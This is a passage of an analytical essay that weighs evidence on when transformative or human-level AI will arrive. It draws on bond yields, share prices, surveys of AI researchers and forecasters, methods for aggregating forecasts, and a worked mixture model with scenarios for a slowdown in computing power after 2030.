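Uncertainty weakens the signal too. A payment is worth almost nothing to someone who is dead or extremely rich, so investors should value a bond roughly as if it paid out only if transformative AI has not arrived. If the chance of arrival before the bond matures in *T* years is *p*, this adds about −ln(1 − *p*)/*T* to the yield. For a 30-year bond, a 10% chance adds only 0.35 percentage points, and a 50% chance adds 2.3 points. Chow and colleagues used a fuller model in which the chance of arrival keeps growing after the date in the first column.

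| Chance of transformative AI, as seen at the start of 2023 | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

A half-point rise in yields could have many causes, but a 13-point rise would be hard to miss. Yields are therefore much better evidence against very early dates than against a modest chance of transformative AI by the 2040s.

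### Whether rates follow growth

The formula is standard economics, but it fits the data only loosely. Chow and colleagues compared real rates with professional forecasters' ten-year growth expectations in surveys covering 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, and expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. If *γ* is about 0.5, as these results suggest, 30% growth would imply a real rate of about 16% instead of 31%. That would still be unprecedented. However, the estimate extends the relation far beyond the data, because forecasters in the survey never expected growth anywhere near 30%.

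There is less evidence that danger raises rates. Chow and colleagues rely mainly on studies of individuals, such as one from Malawi in which people saved more after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. Nobody has measured how a whole economy's interest rates respond to the risk of extinction.

Long-term real rates have risen since the original post. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin puts the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He attributes the rise since the pandemic mostly to central banks fighting inflation, and does not think the rate shows that investors expect explosive growth. He also says that even an expected jump to 5% growth, which would be astounding by American standards, would be hard to detect in interest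 rates.

AI can also raise interest rates by increasing borrowing for investment, even if nobody expects to become rich. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more?*, the five largest investors in data centres spent $200 billion in 2024 and may spend nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Borrowing on that scale should push rates up, though the effect on total investment has been small so far. Federal Reserve policymakers disagree about how AI will affect rates (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026), and other policies make its effect harder to identify. One governor argued in 2025 that tariffs and other fiscal measures were pushing the underlying rate down.

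### Yields fall when new models come out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that long-term US government bond yields fell around major AI model releases. The study covered 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. If faster AI progress leads investors to expect explosive growth, yields should rise when a company releases an impressive model.

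Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that came with earlier dates, and did not change significantly around the other 13. To check whether this was chance, they reran the analysis 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. For the 17 releases, with a window of fifteen trading days on each side, the probability of such a strong result was 0.7%. A test that allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another gave 3%. With a window of thirty days, the two figures were 4% and 12%. Removing any three releases did not change the direction of the result, but sometimes made it statistically insignificant.

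In the simple model, a fall in yields means that investors expect slower growth or think extinction and extreme abundance are less likely. On the second explanation, the average release would have cut the yearly chance of those extreme outcomes by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points over all 30 releases. Investors would have had to start with a chance of at least 2.9% a year in late 2022, which is hard to believe because the whole 30-year real rate was only 1.6% then. It is also odd that investors would grow more doubtful about transformative AI on the same dates that forecasters came to expect it sooner.

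Several other explanations leave room for faster growth. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarised in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. AI enriches people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving determines bond prices may expect lower wages and therefore save more. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth because it will determine how much AI labour each one controls, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%. Transformative AI can evidently raise or lower rates by a large amount, depending on who benefits from it.

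Uncertainty about growth also lowers rates, because people save in case things go badly. If growth follows a bell curve (strictly, a lognormal one) with variance *V*, the formula becomes *r* = *ρ* + *γg* − ½*γ*²*V*. With *γ* at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% would leave the rate unchanged if the standard deviation of growth also rose from zero to about 24 percentage points. Wachter and Wachter inferred from AI companies' investment plans that long-term growth might average about 7% a year, with large risks. In their model, this outlook raises the safe rate by only about half a percentage point.

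Faster growth might also make government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that an extra tenth of a point of productivity growth could lower yields by 0.7 points if investors fully accounted for it. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against this explanation. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also finds that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

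These findings make low yields much weaker evidence that investors expect AI to arrive late, because if good news about AI can lower yields, a low yield may partly reflect confidence in AI. The formula could still hold for growth as fast as 30%, since investors may have learned only about smaller changes.

### Why share prices are a poorer guide

Chow and colleagues give several reasons to distrust AI companies' share prices as a measure of investors' views. Extinction would make every share worthless, so fear of AI lowers prices while hope for AI raises them. The company that builds transformative AI may not be listed on a stock exchange. Even if it is, a government could seize the profits, or the company could give them away.

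Faster growth doesn't reliably raise share prices either. If dividends grow at rate *g* forever, a share is worth its next yearly dividend divided by *r* − *g*. Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 2. With 2% growth, the real rate is 5% and the share is worth 33 times its dividend. With 3% growth, the real rate is 7% and the share is worth only 25 times its dividend. If *γ* is 1, the higher interest rate exactly offsets the faster dividend growth, and if *γ* is below 1, the share price rises. The regressions on growth expectations suggest a *γ* of about 0.5, but another estimate that Chow and colleagues cite implies about 10, so economists can't say with confidence which way share prices should move.

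In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin repeats that higher growth might or might not raise share prices. He and the host, David Beckworth, discuss a widely read essay from February 2026 that imagined AI replacing huge numbers of office workers. Share prices fell around the time the essay spread. Halperin takes this as a sign of how far ahead investors look, but if the essay caused the fall, share prices dropped in response to a scenario in which AI worked extremely well. Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic movement in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia around the releases that moved bond yields.

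### Whether investors have an opinion

Yields can reveal expectations about AI only if investors have some. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' post argued that bond traders have no estimate of the probability of transformative AI, so prices can't reflect one. Others replied that AI was already one of the most discussed industries in the world, and that traders have a strong incentive to look for important things they have ignored. By the post's estimate, a three-percentage-point rise in long-term rates would shift about $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone.

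That reply was more convincing in 2026 than in 2023, because by then almost every large investor must have known about AI. But an investor can know about AI without betting on 30-year interest rates. One commenter pointed out that Jane Street, a trading firm with many employees who follow debates about AI, does not make interest-rate bets that take years to pay off. Another, responding to Chow and colleagues' *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, observed that nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Clients who learned the answer would spend more of their own money, and the analyst's firm would earn nothing.

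A correct bet may also bring little benefit. If rates rise only when transformative AI is about to arrive, the winners will soon be either dead or so rich that the profit hardly matters. Chow and colleagues answer that investors could profit earlier, as soon as other people start to change their minds. A three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of a typical fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by about 60%, and anyone who had bet against the fund could collect long before transformative AI arrived. This is a good answer if opinion shifts gradually, but it is less helpful to someone who expects most investors to be sceptical until the last year or two.

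The commenters also argued about the COVID-19 pandemic. US share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020, although some people in the forum's community had been warning of serious disruption since late January. One commenter found that the crash began just as several countries outside China were reporting ten or more new cases a day. On that reading, investors waited for clear evidence and then reacted quickly. If they treat AI the same way, yields will stay normal until growth is visibly speeding up, which would be too late to help a forecaster.

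Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on rates depends on the kind of economic growth AI brings. If AI creates valuable new products, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people could value extra money as much after getting richer as they did before, and would have good reason to keep saving. Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not rise in that case, though rates would still rise if investors feared extinction.

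### From a yield to a date

To turn a yield into a median date, a forecaster has to know what the yield would have been without AI. If the chance of transformative AI is the same every year, it adds roughly that yearly chance to the real rate. The 30-year real rate was 2.75% in March 2026, 1.15 points above its level at the end of 2022. If AI caused that whole rise and had no effect on the earlier rate, investors gave transformative AI a 1.15% chance each year, which implies a 29% chance by 2056 and a median of 2086. If the rate without AI is instead taken to be −0.4%, its level at the start of 2022, the chance is 3.15% a year and the median is 2048. But the model that Chow and colleagues used predicts a rate of 2.8% without AI, which is enough to account for the whole March 2026 rate.

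The same yield can therefore support a median of 2048, a median of 2086 or no date, depending on the starting rate, and the bond market doesn't show which one is right. The 1990s don't show this either. Real rates rose during that decade's productivity boom, but the economics writer Matthew Klein notes that they started well above today's level.

Yields are still evidence against the most extreme forecasts. If investors were confident that the economy would be growing by 30% a year by the early 2030s, or that everyone would be dead, the 30-year real rate would probably not be 2.75%. Someone who expects either should explain why so much money is invested as if neither will happen. But investors who expect human-level AI in 2030 and only a modest effect on growth could accept the same 2.75%, and so could investors who expect it in 2045 or have never thought about it. Halperin thinks a rapid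 acceleration is quite possible in the long run, but he gives no year for it.

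## Relying on surveys of experts and forecasters

According to the argument from deference, anyone who can't judge the evidence on human-level AI should adopt the typical opinion of people who can. This often gives a date in the 2040s, because recent large surveys of AI researchers and experienced forecasters have produced median dates between 2042 and 2050.

Asking many people helps because some of their mistakes cancel out. How much it helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each of *n* people is typically wrong by *σ* years, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *c*, their average is typically wrong by

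*σ* × √(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

If 1,580 researchers are each typically wrong by 20 years and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts will typically be wrong by about six months. If the correlation between any two researchers' errors is 0.25, the average will typically be wrong by about ten years, and asking a million more researchers would make almost no difference. AI researchers' errors are surely correlated, because they read the same papers and use the same products, but nobody knows how strongly.

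### Who gave which date

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks them when machines will beat people at every task. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* tells respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from simply being human, as in jury service, to consider what is feasible rather than what employers will adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

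*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey results, which gave a median date of 2047 for human-level AI and a 10% chance of it by 2027. The fourth round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026 and gave a median of 2042, but the researchers had answered in December 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI in the survey, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of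 the human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Both years leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. The unconditional median is the year by which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. A straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 puts it at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two separate questions. The panel may also take years to agree that AGI exists, so the experts could expect the system itself somewhat earlier.

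Metaculus has two questions with more specific tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a text-only Turing test, do well on a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and master an old video game. For "general AI", a single system must pass a longer Turing test, answer hard exam and programming questions, and assemble a model car. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the median forecasts were February 2028 for the first and July 2033 for the second. By 26 July, according to Metaculus's own list, the first had moved later, to August 2028, and the second earlier, to October 2032.

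Cybernews ran the most recent poll, a small one, in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech reports that 22.3% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031.

| Who answered | When | What they dated | Median |
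|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 352 researchers | 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 738 researchers | 2022 | Same | 2059 |
| AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers | October 2023 | Same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Same | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
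| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | General AI | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, 103 researchers | October 2026 | AGI, by a looser definition | 2029–2031 |

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median date for human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2050. Someone who deferred to experts then would have arrived at much the same date as someone who defers to them today, although people have learned almost everything they know about modern AI since that survey.

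### Turning many answers into one date

Survey respondents don't usually give a complete forecast. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) combined answers from a 2019 survey into a forecast with a median of 2060. Each respondent had supplied three points, such as the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, defined by two numbers, to each person's points. They then took the median of each number across respondents and drew the curve for that pair. An older method instead averages everybody's probability for each year. The two methods gave almost the same median for the 2019 data, but the averaged curve rose more slowly.

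In a hypothetical example, three people each think human-level AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, but their medians are 5, 20 and 100 years away. Zhang and colleagues' method gives the middle person's forecast, with a median of 20 years, while averaging the probabilities gives a median of 18 years. The chance of arrival within five years is 16% by Zhang and colleagues' method and 23% by averaging. Within fifty years, it is 82% and 71%, respectively. The choice of method hardly affects the median, but it matters a good deal to someone worried about the next five years.

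Zhang and colleagues also point out that their curves always reach 100% eventually. The curves therefore misrepresent the forecast of any researcher who thinks human-level AI may never arrive.

A median forecast does not show how much forecasters disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, attributes about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

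### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts asks some researchers how likely human-level AI is within certain numbers of years, and asks others how many years it will take to reach certain probabilities. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that the second group gave waits 57% shorter, although a person with a clear view would give the same forecast either way. If the first wording produced a median wait of 60 years, the second would produce about 26, which would move a 2019 forecast from 2079 to 2045.

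AI Impacts uses both wordings, which give different results, and combines the answers to get its 2042 date. Neither wording is obviously better. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing effects can shift a date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

The gap between AI Impacts' dates for tasks and for occupations is larger still. It was more than a century in 2022, 69 years in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that she assigns most questions at random. A different mix of respondents is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Perhaps thinking about particular jobs reminds people of difficulties they overlook when thinking about "every task".

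Someone who wants to defer to these researchers must first choose between their estimates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The question about tasks is closer to human-level AI, which is a good reason to prefer 2042, but making that choice requires some of the judgement that the person wanted to leave to the researchers.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked panelists what share of the panel would later say that each one matched reality best. Its report first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. After readers objected, the institute corrected the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected text, the average expert predicts that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected that many panelists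 to misjudge it.

### Who replies

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and 10% of the recipients replied, compared with 15% in 2023. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) doubted the value of results with so few replies, since researchers who see little danger in AI may not have opened the survey.

The same worry applies to dates. Suppose half of the replies put human-level AI by 2042, but researchers who expect it by then are 1.5 times as likely to reply as the others. Then only 40% of all the researchers expect it by 2042, and the true median is later. If researchers who expect it early are instead less likely to reply, perhaps because they are too busy, the true median is earlier.

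AI Impacts tries to limit this bias by paying respondents, sending reminders and keeping the invitation vague. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. But Grace found that researchers with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average, and that they expected human-level AI earlier. Correcting for their lower response rate would move the median earlier.

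The sample probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names. Their employees seem to expect faster progress. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

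It isn't clear how much weight the forecasts of Anthropic's staff deserve. They see the company's new models before anyone else and know what it plans to build. But people who expect AI to change the world soon are more likely to apply for a job there, and employees profit if the company succeeds. Adding them to a survey would correct the bias from leaving out people with inside knowledge, but it would also bias the results toward earlier dates.

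Knowing how to build AI is also different from knowing when it will reach a certain level. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace herself considers the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. She notes that the answers differ so widely that most individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate, though the group as a whole might still do well.

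### The record on questions that have resolved

Nobody can yet check forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but forecasts on shorter-term questions provide some evidence of how accurate forecasters are. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. One question was about AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

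The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both groups thought the result very unlikely. One surprise doesn't prove bad judgement, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute judges from more recent benchmarks that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

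In another example, the institute asked the 2026 panel for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median answers were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Naam's figure for the same model is about 4 hours. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from METR's figure, it would be nearly 7 hours by the end of December.

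Some apparent errors are harder to judge. In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's disputed solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, AI will have done so in 2026, fourteen years before the deadline. The experts would not necessarily have been wrong, because a 60% chance by 2040 includes some chance of a solution as early as 2026.

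Researchers' forecasts have also changed quickly for events that had not yet happened. In 2016, their median forecast for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller was 2059. In 2019, a similar group's median was 2034. At least one of those medians was a poor estimate, and the medians for human-level AI could be poor estimates too.

Forecasters have been tested mostly on questions about benchmarks and contests, and they have a much shorter record on messy work such as running a café. Sarma and colleagues consider the lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses.

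### What a short-run error implies for the median

If forecasters have underestimated AI progress, the correction to their long-run date depends on what they got wrong. If the panel's experts missed a single gain worth two years of progress, their date of 2050 should move to 2048. If they expect progress at half its true speed, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 should shrink to 12, which gives 2038.

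Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that experts misjudge the speed of AI progress, but they may misjudge it more for some kinds of work than for others. Under the institute's definition, AI must outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the occupations that AI masters last. An expert could be badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics contests and still be right about how long AI will take to learn to manage people.

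Superforecasters' estimates have already shifted much earlier. *Futures of Intelligence* cites an earlier panel of 43 who gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2043 and 40% by 2070. In 2026, superforecasters gave an 80% chance that it will arrive this century, with a median date of 2047 if it does, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. That is 23 years earlier than the date to which the previous panel gave the same probability, though the people and the definitions differ.

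AI Impacts' median has also moved earlier in every round. Anyone who confidently expects the next survey's median to be 2037 should adopt 2037 now instead of waiting for other people to catch up. But the past moves are weak grounds for that confidence, because three earlier moves in a row would happen one time in eight even if earlier and later moves were equally likely. Zhang and colleagues also found that when they resurveyed 49 researchers from the 2016 survey, the group's median had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change may be chance.

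The largest surveys are also out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel finished answering nine days before OpenAI announced the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and AI Impacts' respondents answered seventeen months before the panel did. Some well-known forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo saying in November that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, seems likely to happen in 2027 after all. The article describes the people most worried about this as a small circle whose premises remain hotly contested. Their statements are evidence of what some close observers think, but not of how a broad panel would answer now.

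### Whether respondents are extrapolating

People who defer to a survey don't extrapolate a capability trend, but the respondents may have. Surveys usually collect dates without reasons, so there is little direct evidence of how respondents reached their answers. But Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of panelists' explanations to find the main mechanisms behind fast and slow forecasts. Such explanations are useful, though people can't always tell what led them to a forecast.

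The panel's answers about time horizons allow an indirect test. An increase in the 80% horizon from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours at the end of the year requires a doubling about every seven months, METR's rate for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert expected that in 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 will take between two and a half and three years. Superforecasters said 2028, and the general public said 2037.

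The experts seem to have expected the trend to continue for eight months and then slow sharply. They may have had good reasons, such as limits on computing power, or they may have answered the two questions separately and not noticed the conflict. Either way, their date for AGI does not simply restate METR's trend. Someone who thinks the trend will continue disagrees with them specifically about what happens after 2026.

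Respondents clearly react to what AI can do. AI Impacts' median forecast moved twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. No discovery about brains or the history of technology in that period could plausibly explain such a large change.

Many researchers also think current methods lack something needed for human-level AI. In the Cybernews poll, only 19.4% were sure that current methods are enough, and another 26.2% thought they might be. Cybernews did not establish whether these beliefs influenced when anyone expected human-level AI to arrive.

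Some respondents may be deferring to earlier ones. AI Impacts' invitation links to its past surveys, and Metaculus normally shows forecasters the current median. A researcher who has never thought about the date could look up the last result and change it by a few years, which would add hardly any information to the survey.

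## Combining the arguments into one median

A forecaster who finds several of these arguments partly convincing still has to choose one median. The easiest mistake is to treat two arguments as independent when they rest on the same belief.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that current methods will produce human-level AI by the end of 2032. An estimate based on brains then gives an early date, a result the forecaster considers three times as likely if current methods suffice as if they don't. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. A second estimate, based on AI companies' spending plans, seems equally strong. If it were independent of the first, it would raise the chance to 50%. But if both estimates assume the same growth in computing power, the second adds almost nothing, and the chance should stay near 25%.

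| Argument | Premise it shares with others | What it adds to a combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of idea-generation tasks | METR's trend, which most trend forecasts also use | A date, if current methods suffice |
| Missing components | AI's weakness at messy work | Doubt that current methods suffice |
| Brains and evolution | Growth in computing power | A date, if current methods suffice |
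| Base rates | Few, apart from the choice of start date | The length of the wait, if they don't |
| Markets | Few | Doubt about explosive growth by the early 2030s |
| Surveys | All of them, because respondents have heard them | A check on the result |

Arguments from missing components and market prices mostly give a lower limit on when human-level AI will arrive. They should lower the probability of early dates, but something else has to determine which later dates become more probable.

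Someone who averages a date estimated from computing power with a survey median has probably counted computing power twice, because the survey's respondents may have considered it too.

### Why averaging dates misleads

If one forecaster is almost sure that human-level AI will arrive in 2030 and another is almost sure of 2060, the average of their dates is 2045, a year that both consider very unlikely. Averaging also gives no usable date if either forecaster thinks it may never arrive, because the average wait is then infinite.

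We can avoid both problems by averaging the two forecasters' probabilities for each year, as some surveys do, but giving more weight to the forecaster we trust more. If we trust them equally, the average puts about half the probability around 2030 and half around 2060. The median could then be almost anywhere between those years, so it is not worth quoting.

Mixing is the right method for rival accounts of the world, such as "current methods suffice" and "something is missing". Two measurements of the same quantity, such as two estimates of METR's doubling time, should instead be pooled into one estimate more precise than either.

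### A worked example

The example starts at the beginning of 2027 and has two cases. In the early case, current methods suffice and human-level AI arrives by the end of 2032. This roughly fits the duration calculation at recent doubling times and the 2031 median from Cotra's anchors. In the late case, current methods lack something, and the wait follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years, so the chance of arrival is the same each year until it arrives. The median wait is then 13.9 years. Laplace's rule gives a similar median of 15 years when the count starts in 2012, and assuming three missing ideas, found at an average rate of one every five years, gives 13.4 years.

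If *w* is the weight on the early case, the chance of arrival within *t* years, for any *t* of at least six, is

1 − (1 − *w*) × e^(−*t*/20)

The probability reaches 50% when *t* = 20 × ln(2(1 − *w*)). A 30% weight puts the median at 6.7 years, or late 2033, and a 10% weight puts it at 11.8 years, or late 2038. The last two rows of the table also assume that, in the early case, arrival is equally likely at any time in the six years.

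| Weight on the early case | Median | Chance by the end of 2032 | Chance after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Late 2040 | 26% | 30% |
| 10% | Late 2038 | 33% | 27% |
| 20% | Mid-2036 | 41% | 24% |
| 30% | Late 2033 | 48% | 21% |
| 40% | Mid-2032 | 56% | 18% |
| 50% | Late 2031 | 63% | 15% |

The two cases have medians at the end of 2029 and in late 2040. Averaging those dates, with 30% weight on the earlier one, gives mid-2037, nearly four years later than the mixture's median. The double-counting mistake that turned 25% into 50% would shift the median by a similar amount, from early 2035 to late 2031.

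Much of the difference between a median in the early 2030s and one in the late 2030s therefore comes from one weight, and researchers disagree about it. In the Cybernews poll, 19.4% were sure that current methods are enough. Using that share as the weight gives a median of mid-2036, and adding those who thought current methods might be enough gives the end of 2031. Both dates are probably too early, since someone can think current methods are enough without expecting them to succeed by 2032.

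A median after 2040 requires a longer wait in the late case, whatever the weight. If the mean wait is 40 years instead of 20, a 30% weight gives a median of mid-2040 and a 10% weight gives mid-2050.

The example is also close to Scott Alexander's forecast in *My AI Opinions* (2026), which gives a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045 that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. With a 30% weight, the mixture gives 53% and 73% for the same years. But Alexander also gives 25% by 2027, compared with 8% in the mixture, so he must expect current methods to succeed much sooner, if they succeed at all.

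### What happens if 2032 passes

If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2032, that rules out the early case. Only the exponential wait remains, and the median moves to late 2046.

Most of that move comes before 2032. If arrivals in the early case are spread evenly, that case's weight falls from 30% to 20% by the start of 2030, and the median is already mid-2039. A forecaster should expect this shift. In 2027 the mixture gives a 52% chance that human-level AI won't exist by the end of 2032, so a forecaster whose median is late 2033 now will more likely than not have a median of late 2046 six years later. Outsiders will see this as another failed prediction, even if the forecaster has reasoned correctly throughout.

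The forecast also becomes less precise. Its 80% interval initially runs from early 2028 to late 2065. Once the early case has dropped out, the interval runs from early 2035 to 2079, which is about six years wider. AI Futures Project says its own forecasters may also become less confident if dates seem to be moving later, partly because they expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly further into the future.

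### Whether progress slows around 2030

This slower growth is a reason to doubt the late case's constant yearly chance. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), argues that the inputs to AI can keep growing at recent rates until at least 2028 but probably not much beyond 2030. If AI hasn't started to contribute heavily to its own improvement by about 2028 to 2032, the chance of AGI in any later year would fall substantially.

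Chip supply is the best-supported limit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and AI already uses about half of its most advanced capacity, so that share can at most double. After that, growth depends on new factories, which need lithography machines to print the circuits, and only ASML makes those machines. Even at maximum output, ASML might supply enough of them to raise world chip production by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power for AI would grow about 1.56-fold a year, compared with three- to fivefold recently. The 20% figure is an informed guess based on an industry analyst's remarks and a forecast by AI Futures Project.

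Computing power already seems to be in short supply. Wiblin reports that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since December 2025, although computing power normally gets about 30% cheaper each year. He expects memory to run short as well. By 2030, AI companies would be using so much of the world's chips and memory that they could no longer grow by diverting production from phones and games consoles. He gives no figures for memory in that discussion, so the memory limit is hard to assess.

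The power constraint looks easier to overcome. At current sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase by 2030 would take that to 40% or more. New power plants take years to build and can run into regulation. But as 80,000 Hours points out, electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it.

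*Money* for larger training runs depends on whether AI keeps getting more useful. Training runs a hundred times larger than those possible in 2028 would cost trillions of dollars. The leading companies' revenue is about $100 billion a year, and in 2026 it has been growing 5.5-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $10 trillion in under three years. If AI stays poor at messy work, revenue will stall and so will investment. Money is therefore most likely to run short in the late case. That gives little reason to lower the weight on the early case, but it is a good reason to expect a long wait if the early case fails.

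The next table uses the brain-based training requirements to show how much a slowdown would matter. In it, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until the start of 2030. After that, computing power grows 1.56-fold a year, and algorithms either keep improving threefold a year or slow down in proportion.

| Anchor | No slowdown | Only computing power slows | Algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
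| Neural network, medium | 2031 | Early 2032 | Late 2033 |
| Neural network, long | 2033 | Late 2035 | Late 2040 |
| Evolution | 2037 | Late 2041 | Early 2052 |

Under Cotra's weights, the median falls at the medium anchor, so even the worse slowdown delays it by less than three years. A slowdown around 2030 supports a median in the 2040s only for someone who already thinks human-level AI needs far more training than the medium anchor assumes.

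### Better algorithms and automated research

The dates in the middle column may be too early, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Progress also takes an increasing number of researchers, since each discovery tends to make the next one harder. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025, and AI companies can't keep hiring at that rate for long.

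AI might take over the researchers' work, which would remove the shortage of people but not of chips. Wiblin thinks that if Anthropic replaced its whole staff with AI, its research might only double in speed, or it might go ten or twenty times as fast. If the slowed algorithmic progress in the last column doubled, the long anchor would move from late 2040 to mid-2037.

Companies could also get a one-time gain by letting models think longer. On METR's tasks, AI costs about 3% of what a person would, according to a Redwood Research analysis that Wiblin cites. For important work, a company could therefore let a model think about 30 times as long before it cost as much as a human. Returns to extra thinking eventually diminish, so this would make some abilities available sooner without changing the growth rate.

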